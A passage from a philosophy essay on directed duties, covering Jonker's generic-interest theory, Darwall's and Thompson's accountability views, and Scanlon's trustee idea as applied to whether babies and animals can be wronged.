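Jonker tries to repair the interest theory by changing which interests count. In one of his examples, adapted from T. M. Scanlon, a mother promises to leave her daughter a sewing machine. The daughter doesn't want it, because she resents being expected to sew, but she keeps quiet to spare her mother's feelings. In another, Jane promises Diana to look after little Timmy for the night, unless Timmy lets her off. Diana isn't worried about him, but Timmy will be distraught if Jane doesn't come. If promises were owed to whoever cared most about them, Jane's would be owed to Timmy, and it is unclear whether the mother's would be owed to anyone.

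Jonker proposes looking at people's *generic* interests. You have a generic interest in something if it is reasonable, and reasonably foreseeable, that a representative person in your position would take an interest in it. To decide whether there is a duty, we compare the generic interests on each side one pair at a time, and we owe the duty to the person whose generic interest wins. People who receive promises can reasonably want to rely on them, so the duty to keep a promise is owed to them, including to the daughter who hopes her mother will forget the promise.

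This also explains why you shouldn't read someone's diary even if it records only the weather and reading it may do its owner no harm. She could have written something private, and a diary is useful because people can expect others not to look.

Timmy's case is more difficult for the theory than Jonker allows. He says that it isn't generally reasonable for third parties to rely on a promise, because the promisor often can't foresee that they will. That is true of third parties in general, but when the promise is to look after a child, anyone can foresee that the child will care whether the babysitter turns up. Timmy has no generic interest in the promise if we describe his position as "third party", but he seems to have a strong one if we describe it as "child who needs looking after". The theory needs a way to choose the description without already knowing to whom Jane owes her promise.

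Jonker has more success with legal rights that serve the public. He imagines a rich man who inherits the copyright in his stepmother's famous novel. Copyright exists to encourage authors, and the stepson has done nothing to deserve the copyright. But under the law, a copyright holder may reasonably care about who copies the book, so others legally owe it to him not to copy the book. We could say the same about a journalist and his sources. This explains why the duty is owed to the journalist, although the public's interest still explains why we should have such a law.

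For human beings, the reason to respect generic interests goes beyond making their lives go better. Jonker thinks that people have a distinctive capacity to choose what to take an interest in, and that we respect this capacity by leaving room for choices they may never make. He compares this to an antelope's capacity to run, which we would interfere with by tying its legs even if it didn't currently want to run. So the theory begins with interests and ends with something close to a respect-based reason. It is much less clear what the theory adds for beings that don't choose their interests. The weather diary is off limits because its owner might decide to write about something else. When we protect a hen from decisions about her nest, we ask what is good for her, not what she might one day decide to care about.

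### Duties as relations of accountability

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to explain what people owe one another by appealing to their interests. Hart described someone who has a right as "a small scale sovereign", who controls another person's duty and can waive it. Jonker objects that explaining the duty by this control is backwards. A bank can cancel your debt because you owe it the money, and it would be odd to explain the debt by the bank's power to cancel it.

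Stephen Darwall bases his theory of welfare on caring about someone, but he bases his account of rights on holding someone accountable. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he imagines that somebody is standing on your foot. You could try to make him sympathize with your pain so that he wants it to stop, or you could demand that he get off. The first appeals to a fact about your welfare that gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. The second appeals to your authority to make a demand of *him*, and he accepts that authority if he takes the demand seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwall thinks that having a right includes the authority to resist, complain and perhaps seek compensation if someone violates it.

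Michael Thompson's comparison with the law brings out the same difference. When Jones sues Smith, the court decides how things stand between the two of them. When a criminal court finds Smith guilty, its verdict is about Smith, and Jones comes into it only as the person Smith's crime involved. Thompson thinks that wronging someone has the structure of the lawsuit. If he is right, "Smith wronged Jones" means more than that Smith did something wrong and Jones was worse off as a result. R. Jay Wallace develops this kind of view into an account of moral obligation in *The Moral Nexus* (2019). He holds that our obligations correspond to claims other people have against us, so someone we wrong has a special reason to resent what we did, while a bystander can only disapprove.

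These views fit the case of the housemate with the lentil stew well, because she can still demand an explanation from whoever put meat in her food even though her health improved. They also explain why a stranger can't forgive you for missing your sister's flight. But we still need to know why you have authority over your own foot and not over mine, and a natural answer is that you feel it when somebody treads on yours. Jonker therefore thinks the two approaches explain different things: interests explain to whom we owe a duty, and accountability explains what difference it makes that we owe it to them.

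### Babies and animals

Babies and animals can't demand anything in Darwall's sense. If you tread on a dog's paw, the dog may yelp and pull away, but it isn't claiming the authority to tell you to move. If wronging someone means violating a demand she has the authority to make, it is hard to see how anyone could wrong a dog. The table compares a baby and a dog with your sister on the four things she had when you missed her flight.

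| | Adult | Baby | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | She can make it herself | Someone else can make it now, and she may make it later | Only someone else can make it |
| Waiver | She can release you | She can't release anyone yet | It can't release anyone |
| Apology | She can accept or refuse it | She may be able to when she is older | It can't understand one |
| Redress | You can make up for her loss | You can make up for her loss | You can make up for its loss |

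Only redress applies to the dog without difficulty, and redress for a dog consists in doing something good for it, such as taking it to the vet. You can't return its dignity or acknowledge its authority.

A baby can be wronged even if she never becomes able to complain about how others treated her, though babies seem easier to include because most of them will. Suppose a nurse cruelly mistreats two babies, and one dies of an unrelated illness a month later. He surely wronged both, and he didn't wrong the one who died any less because she never learned to speak.

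Someone who holds the accountability view could accept that we can't wrong babies or dogs, but maintain that hurting them is still wrong because of their own pain. This is less extreme than Kant's view that we have duties only to rational beings, because a dog would remain a moral patient. But it implies that a man who tortures a baby wrongs her parents but not the baby, which is very hard to believe.

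### Scanlon's trustee

On Scanlon's theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. A dog can't consider principles, so it can't reject them. Scanlon suggests that people who think we can wrong animals could imagine a trustee who represents the animal, and ask whether the trustee could reasonably reject a principle on its behalf. He also considers the view that an animal's pain gives us a reason not to cause it, even if causing it doesn't wrong the animal.

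The idea of a trustee can't be used to decide who should have one. A lawyer could ask for water on behalf of an oak, and New Zealand law provides for people to speak on behalf of the Whanganui River, but we first have to decide whether we can wrong an oak. A trustee for a painting would have nothing to represent, because nothing is good or bad for a painting and it has no wishes. He could pass on the views of art lovers, but then he would be representing them.

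People who make medical decisions for patients give us some idea of what a trustee could say. If an unconscious woman always refused blood transfusions, her representative can object to one because it goes against her wishes, even if it would save her life. If a patient is too young to have had any wishes about her treatment, her representative normally has to consider what would be best for her. But a baby's trustee can also look ahead. If the baby's parents sign an agreement that she will marry the neighbours' son, the trustee can object that whom she marries will be her decision, even if he will turn out to be an excellent husband. The objections to the transfusion and the marriage are based on the will the person had or is going to have, rather than on her welfare.

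A dog has wants, but it has never had views about how it should live and never will. If you hide a pill in its food, its trustee has no complaint as long as the pill is good for the dog. Perhaps a bear's trustee could object that it is demeaning for a circus to dress the bear in a tutu, even if the bear is comfortable and enjoys the attention. But the trustee is supposed to speak only for the bear, and it is hard to say what the bear's complaint would be, as opposed to that of a person who thinks bears deserve better.

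So the trustee's objections on behalf of an animal probably all start from its welfare, but they can still add something to a calculation of total welfare. In the laboratory, the trustee for the dog that faces 200 units of pain can point out that no other dog stands to suffer more than 10. Contractualists like Scanlon normally compare individual complaints and don't add up small ones to outweigh a large one. If we apply this to animals, the one dog has the strongest complaint and the laboratory should not go ahead, even though the experiment would reduce total pain. A utilitarian would reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts about each dog's welfare.

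Welfare may also leave open *who* owes something to an animal. Suppose a blind man's guide dog becomes too old to work, and a stray of the same age turns up at his door. Both dogs are cold and hungry, and would benefit equally from a meal and a place by the fire, but he has room for only one. Each dog's trustee can say that taking it in would be good for it. Only the guide dog's trustee can add that his dog has spent eight years getting the man safely across the road, and that is his reason for asking this man in particular.
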